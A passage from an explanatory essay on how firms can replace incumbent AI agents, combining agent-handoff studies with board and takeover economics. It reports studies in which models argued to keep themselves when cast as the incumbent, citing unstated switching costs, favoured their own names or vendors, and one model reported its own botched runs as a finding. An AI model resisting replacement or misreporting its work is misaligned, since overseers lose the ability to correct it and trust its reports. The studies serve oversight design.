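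Casamatta and Guembel's result applies more to the people around the agent than to the model. A model has no reputation to protect, but the employee who chose it may have one, and its vendor certainly does. If the firm changes how it does the work, it shouldn't leave that employee in sole charge of the new method. It should also review the old notes, which may contain advice to use the approach it has just given up.

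A vendor can still withdraw a standby model, and even a capable standby lacks what the incumbent has learned on the job.

### What gets lost in the notes

An agent that works for months can't keep everything it has seen in context. It usually writes a summary, continues from that, and later summarises the summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measures what this loses, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must work out that the lamps show how to set the dials. Each attempt earns up to five marks. The rules of any game fit in a 300-character note, and every model given such a note averaged at least 4.6 marks.

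Liu tested six models in two setups. In the first, one model played each game eight times and remembered everything. In the second, eight fresh copies played once each, and each later copy received only a 300-character note from the one before. All six models learned less in the second setup. The chain of copies lost between 19 and 48 percent of what a model gained by remembering, and the eighth copy typically did about as well as a single model on its fourth attempt.

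Two further arrangements show where the loss came from. The table gives the average results of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the last four attempts in the ten games where it lost most.

| What the player had | Average marks out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every attempt | 4.24 |

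A fresh copy of the model given the full record did as well as the model that had played all the earlier attempts. Most of the loss from using notes came from writing each note from the previous one. Some rules become clear only after several attempts, so a writer who has seen one attempt doesn't know which details will matter and leaves them out. Asking for evidence or a list of open questions barely helped. A longer note helped more, and at 1,500 characters the score rose from 1.65 to 3.83.

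These were the worst cases. Over all 56 games, writing from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost. Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size occur in real work. The successors were copies of the same model, and eight short games are far easier to reread than a year of invoices. But the cause of the loss doesn't depend on the games, so a firm has a reason to keep its agent's raw logs even if the agent also keeps good notes.

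### Which kind of record helps a different model

In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested how different models continue the same unfinished work. Their benchmark, HSC-Bench, has 1,039 tasks. In 300 of them, the successor must find the code relevant to a software problem. In the other 739, which are synthetic, it must continue a conversation, an order or a report on coding work without forgetting what has already been settled. Six models took over, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each received either the last part of the previous agent's transcript or a structured record, of the same length, of facts, decisions, finished actions and remaining work.

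The structured record kept 93 percent of the relevant file locations the earlier agent had come across, while the end of the transcript kept 13 percent. All six models found the right code more accurately with the structured record. It also raised the share of continuation tasks in which the successor met every requirement by 7 to 12 percentage points. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52 percent of tasks with the structured record, 45 percent with the end of the transcript and 43 percent with a prose summary. It reached 58 percent with the full history and 85 percent when the researchers told it directly what the final state should be, so much of the difficulty lay in working out what the history implied.

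The structured record's advantage over the transcript is not secure. When Li, Maeda and colleagues also required the successor to report an order's status correctly in one particular field, the structured record did worse for five of the six models, though four of those differences could be due to chance. Successors can also repeat finished work despite a good record, as two did in 114 takeovers where the structured record listed an address change as complete. This is harmless for an address change but would not be for a payment.

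Neither benchmark tests a successor from another company that has to complete real work. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) did, on 113 long software tasks and a separate set of command-line tasks, to study saving money by having an expensive model start a task and a cheaper one finish it. On the software tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 alone solved 67 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna alone solved 60 percent. When Opus started and Luna took over about a third of the way through, they solved 76 percent at 71 percent less cost than Opus alone, so the change of vendor was evidently no great obstacle.

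As in Ganz and colleagues' experiments, the best way to pass on the log depended on which model was stronger. When the small open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B started software tasks and Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3 took over early, Kimi solved 48 percent of them with the whole log in its prompt and 62 percent with the log in a file it could consult. Kimi alone solved 73 percent. When Kimi started and Qwen finished, Qwen usually did better with the log in its prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception, and the researchers suspect that this is partly because its vendor doesn't reveal its full reasoning. A vendor can therefore withhold some of an incumbent agent's reasoning even when the firm has kept every log.

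Li, Jiang and colleagues also told three expensive models when to hand over and left the decision to them. Kimi K3 never handed over, GLM-5.3 did on 6 of 113 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did on all of them. Kimi may be bad at following such an instruction, so this doesn't show that it was protecting its position. Either way, a firm shouldn't rely on the incumbent to say when it is time for a successor. The researchers had better results with a small separate model trained to watch the work and decide when to hand over.

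### Four choices for a firm

Firms don't need to prepare a successor for every agent. The small companies McConnell and Qi studied seem to lose by planning for succession, and a firm could replace a meeting-notes agent in an afternoon. But the wholesaler's invoice agent would cost $70,000 to hand over, so the firm has four things to settle.

The incumbent agent is a poor choice to write the handover record, because it will probably work from its own summaries. It is better to store the raw logs outside the vendor's systems and have the standby model write the record from them, under fixed headings, with a member of staff correcting the facts. The record should list completed payments separately, and the payment system should refuse duplicates. The record has failed if the standby makes as many mistakes with it as with the files alone, or if rereading the logs keeps turning up rules missing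 from the record.

The firm also has to decide how often to test the successor. A standby last tested in the spring may lack information about a supplier added in June. The wholesaler could run a trial every three months, and also before a contract renewal or after a large change to the agent's instructions. If a trial reveals a saving of $2,000 a week three months earlier than the firm would otherwise have found it, the trial is worth $26,000. The measured handover cost should stay roughly level across trials. If it rises from $70,000 to $85,000 and then $110,000, the incumbent is accumulating knowledge faster than it is being recorded.

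Trials also let the firm pay part of the handover cost in advance. If the wholesaler spent $30,000 on connections and instructions for the standby now, a later switch would cost only $40,000 more. Over six months, switching would gain it $12,000 instead of losing it $18,000. If the firm never switches, the $30,000 buys only protection in an emergency and in negotiations over price.

The third choice is whether the standby comes from the same vendor as the incumbent. A newer model from that vendor is usually cheaper to move to and is a good replacement for a model that has started making mistakes, but it doesn't protect the firm if the vendor raises its prices or has an outage. A firm that can afford only one standby should usually choose another vendor's model, even a slightly weaker one. The incumbent shouldn't make the choice, since models may favour successors from their own vendor. The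 firm has chosen wrongly if an outage stops both models at once, or if the vendor's renewal offer rises by about as much as it would cost to leave.

Finally, the firm has to decide how much of the work its own staff should still be able to do. Matching 10,000 invoices a week by hand would take 500 hours at three minutes each, so the wholesaler can't keep enough people to replace the agent, but it can keep enough to pay urgent suppliers during an outage and recognise a wrong answer. Staff could match a random 200 invoices a week by hand, without seeing the agent's answers. This would take ten hours and give the firm a regular measure of how good its human alternative is. The skill is fading if those 200 take longer each month or contain more errors, and it has probably gone if nobody can explain an unusual invoice without asking the agent.

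## Choosing who judges the incumbent

A tested standby is little use to the wholesaler if whoever reviews the trial results would rather keep the current agent. Companies have the same problem when a board decides whether to replace a chief executive, because some directors may be his employees, his friends, or people he picked for the board. The usual remedy is to appoint independent directors, and economists have studied for decades how well that works.

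### Outside directors

An inside director is also an executive of the company, so the chief executive can promote or dismiss her. An outside director has no management job there. Outsiders may still have social or professional ties to the chief executive, and some researchers put those who do in a separate "gray" category. A director with few ties should find it easier to scrutinize the chief executive's record and vote against him.

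Many directors don't see judging managers as their main job. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) cites surveys published in 1992 in which 75 percent of directors said they set the company's strategy and direction, 45 percent said they oversaw top managers, and 26 percent said they hired and fired them. Very few of these directors were American. Studies based on interviews in the 1970s and 1980s found that American boards did dismiss poor performers, though often reluctantly. Dismissals have become more common since.

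*Outside directors and CEO turnover* (Weisbach, 1988) is an early study of whether outside directors affect decisions about replacing chief executives. Later research has generally found that boards with more outsiders make better decisions about replacing chief executives, and also about executive pay, acquisitions and poison pills. Yet the proportion of outsiders on a board isn't correlated with company performance.

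Both results are hard to interpret because companies choose their boards to suit their circumstances. Adams and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary firms, one of which has a larger board and weaker results. That firm may have a harder business to oversee and already have the best board for it, in which case shrinking the board would make its results worse. Similarly, a company in trouble may bring in outside directors, which would hide any good they do. The finding on dismissals could instead overstate the effect of outside directors, because shareholders determined to hold a chief executive to account may also insist on having them.

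### How a successful chief weakens the board

A board can also lose its independence over time. In Hermalin and Weisbach's 1998 model, the directors watch a chief executive's results and revise their opinion of his ability. If he looks poor, they can replace him. If he has done well, the company would struggle to find anyone as good, so he can bargain over both his pay and the make-up of the board. The directors then decide whether to put effort into examining his ability more closely. An independent board is more likely to do so, and a closer look can only put his job at greater risk, so he bargains for a less independent board.

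The directors give way on independence more readily than on pay. They think the board is already about as independent as it should be, so a small loss of independence costs the company little, while an extra dollar of pay costs it a full dollar. Suppose the CEO would give up $100,000 of pay for each outside director he could replace with a friend. The first replacement costs the company $10,000 in weaker oversight, the second costs $30,000, and each one after that costs $20,000 more than the last. The directors will concede five seats, at a total cost of $250,000, to avoid raising his pay by $500,000. They would refuse the sixth, which would cost $110,000, and pay him the $100,000 instead.

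The evidence mostly fits. According to Adams and colleagues, one study found that boards were less independent where the chief executive had served longer or owned more shares. Another found that the chief executive's pay depended less on the share price as tenure and the proportion of insiders on the board rose. In a third, boards were more independent where the chief executive had served longer, but the link was not statistically significant. These are all correlations, and a company may have good reason to watch a proven manager less closely.

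Counting outsiders can miss this kind of influence. A director invited by the chief executive may qualify as independent because she has no business or family tie to him, yet still feel that she owes him her seat. Such directors are called co-opted. After ten years in the job, a chief executive might face a board made up almost entirely of outsiders who all joined after he did. To assess how freely they could judge him, an investor would need to know when each one joined and who proposed them.

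Directors may also keep their doubts to themselves. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Warther in which each director forms a private opinion of the chief executive, and a director who speaks against him risks losing her seat if she is in the minority. A board could then keep a chief executive whom most of its members privately want to replace.

### Where the judge gets its information

Even a determined board may know only what the chief executive lets it find out. In a model by Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues, which Adams and colleagues also describe, a manager finds a project and knows what it will earn, but the directors learn this only if he goes ahead. If they dismiss anyone who does nothing, a manager may take on a project that he knows will lose $4 million in order to keep his job.

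The directors could instead promise to keep the manager whatever he does, but then they couldn't remove a bad one. A third policy is to keep him only if the project's result is above some cutoff, and the best cutoff may be a small loss. If able managers have small losses more often than poor ones do, a small loss is evidence of ability. The board may therefore be right to let a new chief executive make some mistakes.

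A judge can also have its own reasons to favour the incumbent's plans. In a model by Graziano and Luporini, only a large shareholder on the board is willing to monitor the manager, but he gains privately if the company follows certain strategies. The company may do better with two boards, as in much of continental Europe, so that the person who monitors the manager has no say over strategy.

A firm that wants an independent judge should therefore ask who appointed the judge, who can remove it, whether its information comes from the incumbent, and whether it gains if the incumbent stays. The usual definition of an outside director mainly covers the last question. Some economists think a less independent board can be better for the company, an argument that belongs with the later discussion of making replacement acceptable to the incumbent.

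All three questions apply to AI agents. An agent that can start other agents may send its work to a copy of itself for review, much as a chief executive might choose his own board. The employee who directs an agent often decides how to evaluate it, and the vendor may supply the software that reports the agent's performance. Oversight can also weaken as it does in Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, although the agent doesn't have to bargain. If the wholesaler's staff match 200 invoices a week by hand and rarely find a mistake, cutting the sample to 150 seems to lose almost nothing, and so does cutting it again to 100. The firm can guard against this by fixing the sample size when it first deploys the agent and letting only somebody outside the team reduce it.

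### Asking a model whether to replace it

The simplest way to evaluate an AI agent is to ask it, and a firm that has delegated most of its purchasing analysis may do this without thinking. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested what advice the firm would get. They generated 1,000 decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another. Each included the two systems' scores on three to five benchmarks, and the newer system scored about two percentage points higher on average.

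The researchers had each model make every decision twice, telling it once that it was the system already in use and once that it was the proposed replacement. The scores were the same both times, so the advice should have been the same too. A two-point improvement may not be worth the trouble of switching, but then a model should recommend against switching in both roles. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, and switching when it was the new one.

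Of the 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40 percent of the decisions.

| Model | Advice favoured its own role both times |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

A model that decided by tossing a coin would score 25 percent, but it would also argue against its own role 25 percent of the time. Of the six models for which Migliarini and colleagues give a full breakdown, five argued against their own role in at most 1 percent of decisions, so their reversals were not random.

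Models defending their place often brought up costs that nobody had mentioned. In one example, a model acknowledged in its written reasoning that the new system was better on all four benchmarks, then listed stability, interpretability and integration costs as arguments for keeping the old one. Models in the role of the replacement tended to dismiss such costs as negligible. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two points better, because that left the most room for argument. The wholesaler's choice was in that range, since its agent matched 96 percent of invoices correctly and the alternative 97 percent.

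Switching has costs, such as the wholesaler's $70,000 handover, so reluctance to switch isn't proof of bias. To separate bias from justified reluctance, Migliarini and colleagues had several open-weight models compare the systems as outsiders with no role. These neutral judges also tended to keep the old system when the improvement was small, and switched to the new one as the improvement grew. Overall, they agreed more with the advice that models gave as the replacement. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, for example, agreed with its own neutral verdict about 87 percent of the time as the replacement but only 32 percent of the time as the system in use. For a version of the same model trained to reason at length before answering, the figures were about 74 and 68 percent.

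The table shows how much the wording of the request matters for the same two models. It gives the percentage of decisions in which each model favoured its own role both times.

| Addition to the instructions | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
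| Put the company's utility above your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Describing the successor as a continuation of the incumbent reduced the bias in both models. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one pair and the Thinking model's baseline varied between runs by almost as much as the 16.5-point drop. This is also a poor remedy when the successor comes from another vendor, because the firm would have to give its judge false information. Ordering the judge to accept replacement reduced the bias most, but it dictates the decision, so the judge no longer evaluates the candidates.

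Anyone who chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge because of the 3.5 percent figure would run into a different problem, because it tends to favour the newcomer. In a separate test, Migliarini and colleagues told models their real names and showed them published benchmark results for real competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to give way to nearly every challenger, at rates between 51 and 100 percent, including GPT-5, which had scored 68.6 percent on a test of graduate-level science compared with Claude's 83.4 percent. In the main experiment, it argued against its own role in about 24 percent of decisions. A judge that always favours the newcomer would make the firm pay handover costs for models that are no better.

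The other models in that test tended to favour their own vendor. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor Gemini 3 Pro 89 percent of the time but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 percent, although the researchers rated Claude's results as stronger. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also preferred GPT-5.2 to models from other vendors, citing reasons such as "ecosystem compatibility". Compatibility can be an advantage, and the test can't show whether the preference came from deliberate tuning or from what the models had read about product families. Either way, the effect is the same for a firm that depends more on its vendor than on any one model, because the incumbent would recommend a replacement that keeps the vendor in place.

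Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the percentages are not a guide to what a firm would find today. The rates were already changing quickly then, with GPT-5.2's three times GPT-5.1's. The method will stay useful longer than the results, because a firm can put its own decision to any model in both roles for very little money.

### A preference for whatever name it has

In the two-role results, the same model defended the old system in one role and the new one in the other, so the system it defended depended on the role it was given. The results therefore do not show that models exist like the hypothetical one in the earlier discussion of AI incumbents, which pursues being chosen for use as an end in itself.

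Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) studied this in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, which covers 72 experiments on eight models. In the simplest, a model saw a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had to write one of two AI names beside each. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched their own names with pleasant words and their competitors' names with unpleasant ones between 87 and 98 percent of the time. The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through its developer interface, which leaves out the website's standing instruction that the model is ChatGPT.

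Adding one line about the model's identity restored its preference for itself. When the line falsely said it was Gemini, GPT-4o matched the good words with Gemini almost every time. The model even favored Kingo, an invented name that no model could have read about, when told that was its name.

The name a model was given also affected its business advice. The researchers posed as executives and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate a job candidate who had praised an AI model, a security product built on one, and a hospital chatbot that ran on one. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the model gave a significantly higher rating to the option connected with the model it had been told it was. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it rated the safety of a GPT-powered hospital chatbot at 4.8 out of 7 and a Gemini-powered one at 4.6. When it was told that it was Gemini, it rated them at 4.6 and 5.1.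 Across all answers, the ratings favoured the connected option 65.6 percent of the time, and an instruction to be neutral and unbiased reduced this only to 64.9 percent.

Most of the differences were under a quarter of a point, so they would rarely outweigh a clear difference in quality. They would matter in close decisions, where the two-role test also found the most bias.

Lehr and colleagues don't think the models were just playing a role, mainly because asking them to be neutral hardly reduced the preference. That is weak evidence, because a model might keep playing a role unless someone removes it. They also found that the models preferred words such as "me" and "myself" even when they had no name, which is harder to explain as acting. Whether or not the models were acting, a preference that moves to a rival when one line of text changes doesn't look like a settled plan to keep a particular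 product in use. But the experiments can't rule out that a model wants to stay in use and believes what it is told about its identity, because such a model would behave the same way.

The results suggest that a firm using a model as a judge should take the easy precaution of leaving out the judge's name and the names of the systems it is comparing, since GPT-4o showed no preference between names when it couldn't identify its own. This won't always be enough, because some models can identify themselves without being told what they are, and a model may recognise its own unlabelled writing.

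### Judges that make the same mistakes

A model may overrate its own work even if nobody has told it that its job is at stake. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six leading models real tasks from their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager or a second model relying only on that report would have been misled.

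Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models a few weeks later. None of the six met the standard for employees, so a firm that uses such models still needs someone to check their work.

Earlier studies that Lehr and colleagues review found that models favour their own judgments, and those of other models in the same family, even after allowing for differences in quality. So a second opinion from the same vendor is not fully independent, even if the second model has never seen the first one's work.

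A model can also favour another without any preference for it, if both make the same mistakes. Suppose the wholesaler uses a checking model to compare its agent with the alternative on 10,000 invoices. The agent gets 400 wrong and the alternative 300. The checker also gets 400 wrong, and on 300 of these it gives the same wrong answer as the agent, perhaps because the same vendor trained the checker and the agent on similar documents. The checker shares no mistakes with the alternative.

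The checker marks any answer that differs from its own as wrong. It disagrees with the agent on 200 invoices, 100 where the agent is wrong and 100 where the checker is. It disagrees with the alternative on 700, 300 where the alternative is wrong and 400 where the checker is. The wholesaler would see error rates of 2 percent for the agent and 7 percent for the alternative, when the true rates are 4 and 3 percent, and would keep the worse system.

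If staff looked only at the invoices where the models disagree, they would find some of the checker's mistakes but none of the 300 it shares with the agent. They should also look at a random sample of the invoices where the two agree. With these figures, they would find about six errors in every 200. If they find almost none, the checker's agreement is good evidence that the agent is right. How much two models' mistakes overlap depends on the work, so a firm should measure the overlap on its own invoices and not assume that different brands of model make different mistakes.

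### Which judge for which decision

Decisions about an agent range from whether one invoice is right to whether the firm should leave its vendor. A judge that is good enough to check the invoice may be poorly suited to decide about the vendor.

| Decision | Suitable judge | What the judge should work from |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer right? | Another vendor's model, with staff checking a random sample | The original documents, without the agent's explanation |
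| Should we move to the same vendor's newer model? | Staff who compare unlabelled results | A trial on recent work |
| Should we change vendor? | A manager who neither chose the vendor nor runs the agent | The trial's costs in money, and an outside estimate of the handover |
| Can this workflow do without the employee who built it? | The employee's manager | A colleague's attempt to run it alone |
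| Should people do this work instead? | Somebody whose job doesn't depend on the answer | Staff results on the same cases |

Models are most useful for the first decision because there are thousands of answers to check, and one mistake in judging does little harm. Before relying on a model to check answers, the firm should look for errors it shares with the model being checked. A model can also help with the larger decisions by summarising results or looking for gaps in the case for switching, but it should pass two tests first. In the first, the firm asks the model for advice on the same decision three times, once in the role of the incumbent, once in the role of the challenger and once with no role, and rejects it if its advice changes with the role. The second test detects deference, which the first can't, by including cases in which the challenger is clearly worse and checking whether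 the model recommends it anyway.

Whoever writes the recommendation should give a figure and a source for every cost of switching. "Integration risk" is a fair objection if the trial showed that reconnecting the accounting software would cost $30,000, but not if the incumbent is the only source for it.

People who judge the agent have interests too. An employee who can direct it better than anyone else will probably want to keep it, while one whose work it might take over has a reason to rate it poorly. At the wholesaler, the manager who runs the agent would have to work through the four bad weeks after a switch, so she shouldn't decide alone. But whoever decides should hear from her, because she knows things nobody else does, such as which suppliers complain about late payment. It would help if everyone involved wrote down an opinion before meeting. Otherwise, like the directors in Warther's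 model, they may keep quiet when they think they are outnumbered.

A careful judge also changes which replacements are worth trying. Adams and colleagues describe a 2005 model in which Hermalin argues that a diligent board should be more willing to hire an outsider, whose ability it knows less about, because it will notice and act if the choice turns out badly. Suppose a new AI model has an even chance of saving the wholesaler $4,000 a week or costing it $4,000 a week more than the present agent. If the wholesaler never checks, it gains nothing on average by trying the model. By checking after four weeks and switching back if the model is bad, it would lose $16,000 in the bad case and gain $208,000 over a year in the good one, an average gain of $96,000. The wholesaler should try the model if the trial and the switch back cost less than that.

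## Using outside rivals, from takeovers to competing models

The wholesaler can try a new model only if somebody at the firm agrees, and the manager in charge may prefer the agent she has. Shareholders are in a similar position when a friendly board keeps a poor chief executive. Their one remedy that doesn't need the board's consent is to sell their shares to a buyer who will replace him.

### How a hostile takeover removes a manager

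Suppose a company has a million shares trading at $80 each. It owns a railroad worth $50 million under its present managers and a chain of hotels worth $30 million. A specialist hotel company would pay $50 million for the hotels, but the managers won't sell and the directors won't make them. A bidder borrows money and offers to buy shares directly from shareholders for more than $80. Once he has a majority, he elects new directors, who dismiss the managers and sell the hotels. The railroad and the cash from the sale are together worth $100 million, and the cash repays much of the loan.

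The law professor Henry Manne argued in 1965 that a badly run company's share price falls below what it would be under better managers, and that the further it falls, the more a bidder stands to gain. In 1983 Jensen and Richard Ruback reviewed the evidence and found that target shareholders gained about 30 percent in successful bids made directly to them, while the bidders' own shareholders gained about 4 percent.

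Those premiums show that somebody expects the company to be worth more under new control, but not why. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, accept that hostile takeovers raise the combined market value of the two companies, but argue that part of the gain can come at the expense of employees and suppliers, because new owners can save money by breaking the old managers' unwritten promises to them.

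A takeover can also remove a chief executive whom a lenient board is protecting, but it is much less effective against the railroad's chief executive. Once the track is laid, his company is worth more with him than with the best alternative, so a bidder who planned to replace him would lose money at today's share price unless she knew of a better successor than the board did.

### Why small shareholders hold out

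*Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) showed that a company with many small shareholders can be badly run and still be safe from a takeover. Suppose its shares are worth $80 under the current managers and would be worth $100 under a bidder, who offers $90 a share on condition that he gets a majority. A woman with a hundred shares knows that her decision won't affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds, the shares she kept will be worth $100 each, and if it fails, she will still have shares worth $80. She does best to keep them, as does everyone else, so the bid fails, even though they would all have gained $10 a share by selling at $90. To succeed, the bidder would have to offer the full $100, which would leave him nothing to cover the cost of bidding.

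Grossman and Hart propose that the company's charter let a successful bidder withhold some of the gain from shareholders who held out. For instance, if the charter lets him sell himself company assets at a price low enough to bring the remaining shares down to $88, shareholders will accept $88, and he makes up to $12 a share. A bidder can also buy some shares before anyone knows his plans. If he buys 5 percent of the company at $80 a share, he gains $1 million on those shares even if he pays $100 for all the others.

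*Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* points out that the hold-out problem is less severe when nobody knows whether the bid will succeed. Suppose the bidder promises to buy at $90 whether or not it does. If shareholders were sure the bid would fail, they would all sell, since $90 is more than $80, and it would succeed. If they were sure it would succeed, they would all keep their shares, and it would fail. So they can't be sure of either outcome. With an even chance of success, a share is worth $90 on average to somebody who keeps it, the same as the offer, and some bids at that price will succeed.

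Activist investors, who buy a small stake and campaign for changes without taking control, face a similar obstacle. An activist who owns 5 percent of a company and raises its value by $20 million gets $1 million of the gain but pays for the whole campaign. *Activism and Takeovers* distinguishes activism from takeovers by timing. Passive shareholders share in an activist's gains after the improvement, whereas in a takeover they demand their share in advance, through the price.

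### What happened when states made takeovers harder

New York passed a business combination law in 1985, and twenty-nine other states had followed by 1991. Under these laws, an outsider who buys more than a set percentage of a company's shares without the board's prior approval can't merge with the company or acquire its assets for three to five years. The bidder in the example could still buy the shares, but he couldn't count on using the hotels to repay his loan. The directors could in effect veto such a takeover, and the managers had a great deal of influence over the directors.

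Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used state antitakeover laws to study what managers do when they have less reason to fear a takeover. Often a single company that expected a bid had lobbied for the law. Lawyers nicknamed Arizona's the "Greyhound Bill" because Greyhound executives had practically written it. Every other company incorporated in the state then got the same protection without asking for it.

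Takeover law also follows the state where a company is incorporated, not the states where it has plants. Delaware's 1988 law protected the managers of a company incorporated in Delaware with a plant in New York, but not those of a company incorporated in California with a plant nearby. The local economy affected both plants alike, so any gap that later opened between them was probably due to the law. Bertrand and Mullainathan made this comparison for the plants of about 1,000 manufacturing companies between 1976 and 1995.

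| Outcome | Average over the period | Change after a law |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly wage | $7.61 | +1.3% |
| Office workers' wages | – | about +4% |
| Chance that the company closes or sells a plant in a year | 9% | −2.5 points |
| Chance that a plant is newly built or bought in a year | 6% | −1.9 points |
| Plant's productivity rank within its industry | – | −1.3 percentiles |
| Return on capital | 21% | −0.8 points |

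Company size and spending on existing plants did not change measurably. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average protected manager prefers a quiet life to building an empire. He avoids closing old plants because that means layoffs and a fight with the union, and he avoids opening new ones because that also takes a lot of effort. He pays higher wages to keep peace with the staff. The one sign of empire-building was that employment in head offices and other administrative sites rose by roughly 8 to 11 percent.

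The fall in new plants fits poorly with Shleifer and Vishny's account, in which a manager expands the business he is good at. But it may partly reflect managers who, once protected by law, had less need to make themselves indispensable by spending. In a separate study, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that chief executives' pay rose in protected companies, and rose more where no large shareholder sat on the board, which fits the idea that protection helps managers bargain for pay.

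The changes in wages, closures and productivity started around the time the laws passed and grew over the next few years, as one would expect if the laws caused them. But openings were 1.7 points higher than usual in the year before a law passed, so some of their later fall may be a correction. Two other results are less secure. The rise in production workers' wages lost statistical significance when Bertrand and Mullainathan looked only at states that eventually passed a law. The fall in return on capital almost disappeared when they let plants of different sizes respond differently to each year's events.

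### Counting a company's own defences

Companies also adopt their own takeover defences. In 2003 Gompers, Ishii and Metrick scored about 1,500 large companies by how many of 24 provisions weakening shareholders' rights they had. An investor who bought shares in the companies with the fewest provisions and sold short those with the most would have earned 8.5 percent a year more than expected during the 1990s. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell reported in 2009 that six of the provisions accounted for the result. These were staggered boards, poison pills, golden parachutes, and three rules that make it harder for shareholders to change the bylaws, change the charter or approve a merger.

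The extra return had disappeared by the 2000s. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang later attributed this to learning. Once investors know that well-defended companies tend to disappoint, they pay less for the shares, and anyone who buys them afterwards earns an ordinary return. If so, the defences may do as much harm as before. Alternatively, the 1990s result may have been partly luck, or may have come from differences between the companies that had little to do with their defences.

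Counting defences also has a weakness that more data would not fix, because a board without a poison pill can usually adopt one as soon as a bidder appears. Lawyers call this possibility a shadow pill. *Shadow pills, visible pill policy, and firm value* (2026) points out that studying only the pills already in place may therefore miss much of their effect. Managers may also adopt a pill early because they expect trouble, in which case the pill would not have caused the poor results that follow.

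Researchers have re-examined staggered boards most thoroughly. In 2017, Cremers, Litov and Sepe followed companies over time and found no evidence that adopting a staggered board lowers a company's value. Value tended to rise at companies that do a lot of research or depend on long relationships with customers and suppliers. Directors who can't lose their seats all at once can make more believable long-term promises, a benefit that Shleifer and Summers thought takeovers destroy.

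### How much of the evidence survives

The studies of state laws have a bigger problem. Courts upheld the poison pill in the mid-1980s, and legal scholars have long argued that a company whose board can use a pill gains almost nothing from a state law as well. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, agree that the size and even the direction of a law's effect depend on the state's other laws, the company's own defences and important court decisions. They add that many of the companies a law protected are known to have lobbied for it or were otherwise not protected by chance. When they accounted for all this in nine earlier studies, the conclusions changed.

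Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, applied current statistical methods to the usual approach and found little evidence that the laws had any consistent effect on what companies did.

Product-market competition may matter more than antitakeover laws. Giroud and Mueller found in 2010 that after these laws passed, operating performance fell and wages and overheads rose only in industries with little competition. This makes sense, because managers have less room to avoid hard decisions when their customers can leave. But the study relies on the same laws as Bertrand and Mullainathan's, so Baker's criticism applies to it too.

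The premiums that buyers pay are the firmest evidence left. They show that some companies are clearly worth much more to someone else. Incumbents can stop such sales. The quiet life remains a plausible account of how protected managers behave, but nobody can reliably measure its effect. A separate survey by Karpoff and Wittry concludes that takeover defences have both costs and benefits, which vary between companies and over a company's life. A board shouldn't expect a predictable gain from giving up its defences.

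### Investments that outsiders can't value

A manager can keep bidders away without any legal device. Stiglitz and Edlin start from the fact that rival managers and takeover artists take part in the bargaining over his pay, since the board can threaten to turn to them, so he gains if he can discourage them. In the 1995 version of their argument, as summarised in Stiglitz (2004), *Information and the Change in the Paradigm in Economics, Part 2*, managers can make takeovers less of a threat by widening the gap between what they know about the company and what outsiders know.

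Suppose a project is worth either $60 million or $100 million under the incumbent, with even chances, and only he knows which. A rival could add $10 million in either case, so the project is worth $90 million to her on average. If she offers $85 million, the incumbent will find a backer to outbid her if the project is worth $100 million under him, and let her have it if it is worth $60 million. She would win only when the project is worth $70 million to her, and lose $15 million. To win the good project as well, she would have to pay at least $100 million for a project worth $90 million to her on average. She therefore offers no more than $70 million, and the good project stays with the incumbent even though she would run it better.

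If everybody could see the project's value, she would win it either way. The incumbent may therefore invest the company's money in an unproven technology even when an office building, whose rent anyone can look up, would be worth slightly more.

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the rival would manage the asset worse than the incumbent. Here she would manage it better but can't tell whether it is worth having. The board can solve this by letting her inspect the asset, which wouldn't help in Shleifer and Vishny's model because more information wouldn't make the rival better at the job.

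### Going over the manager's head

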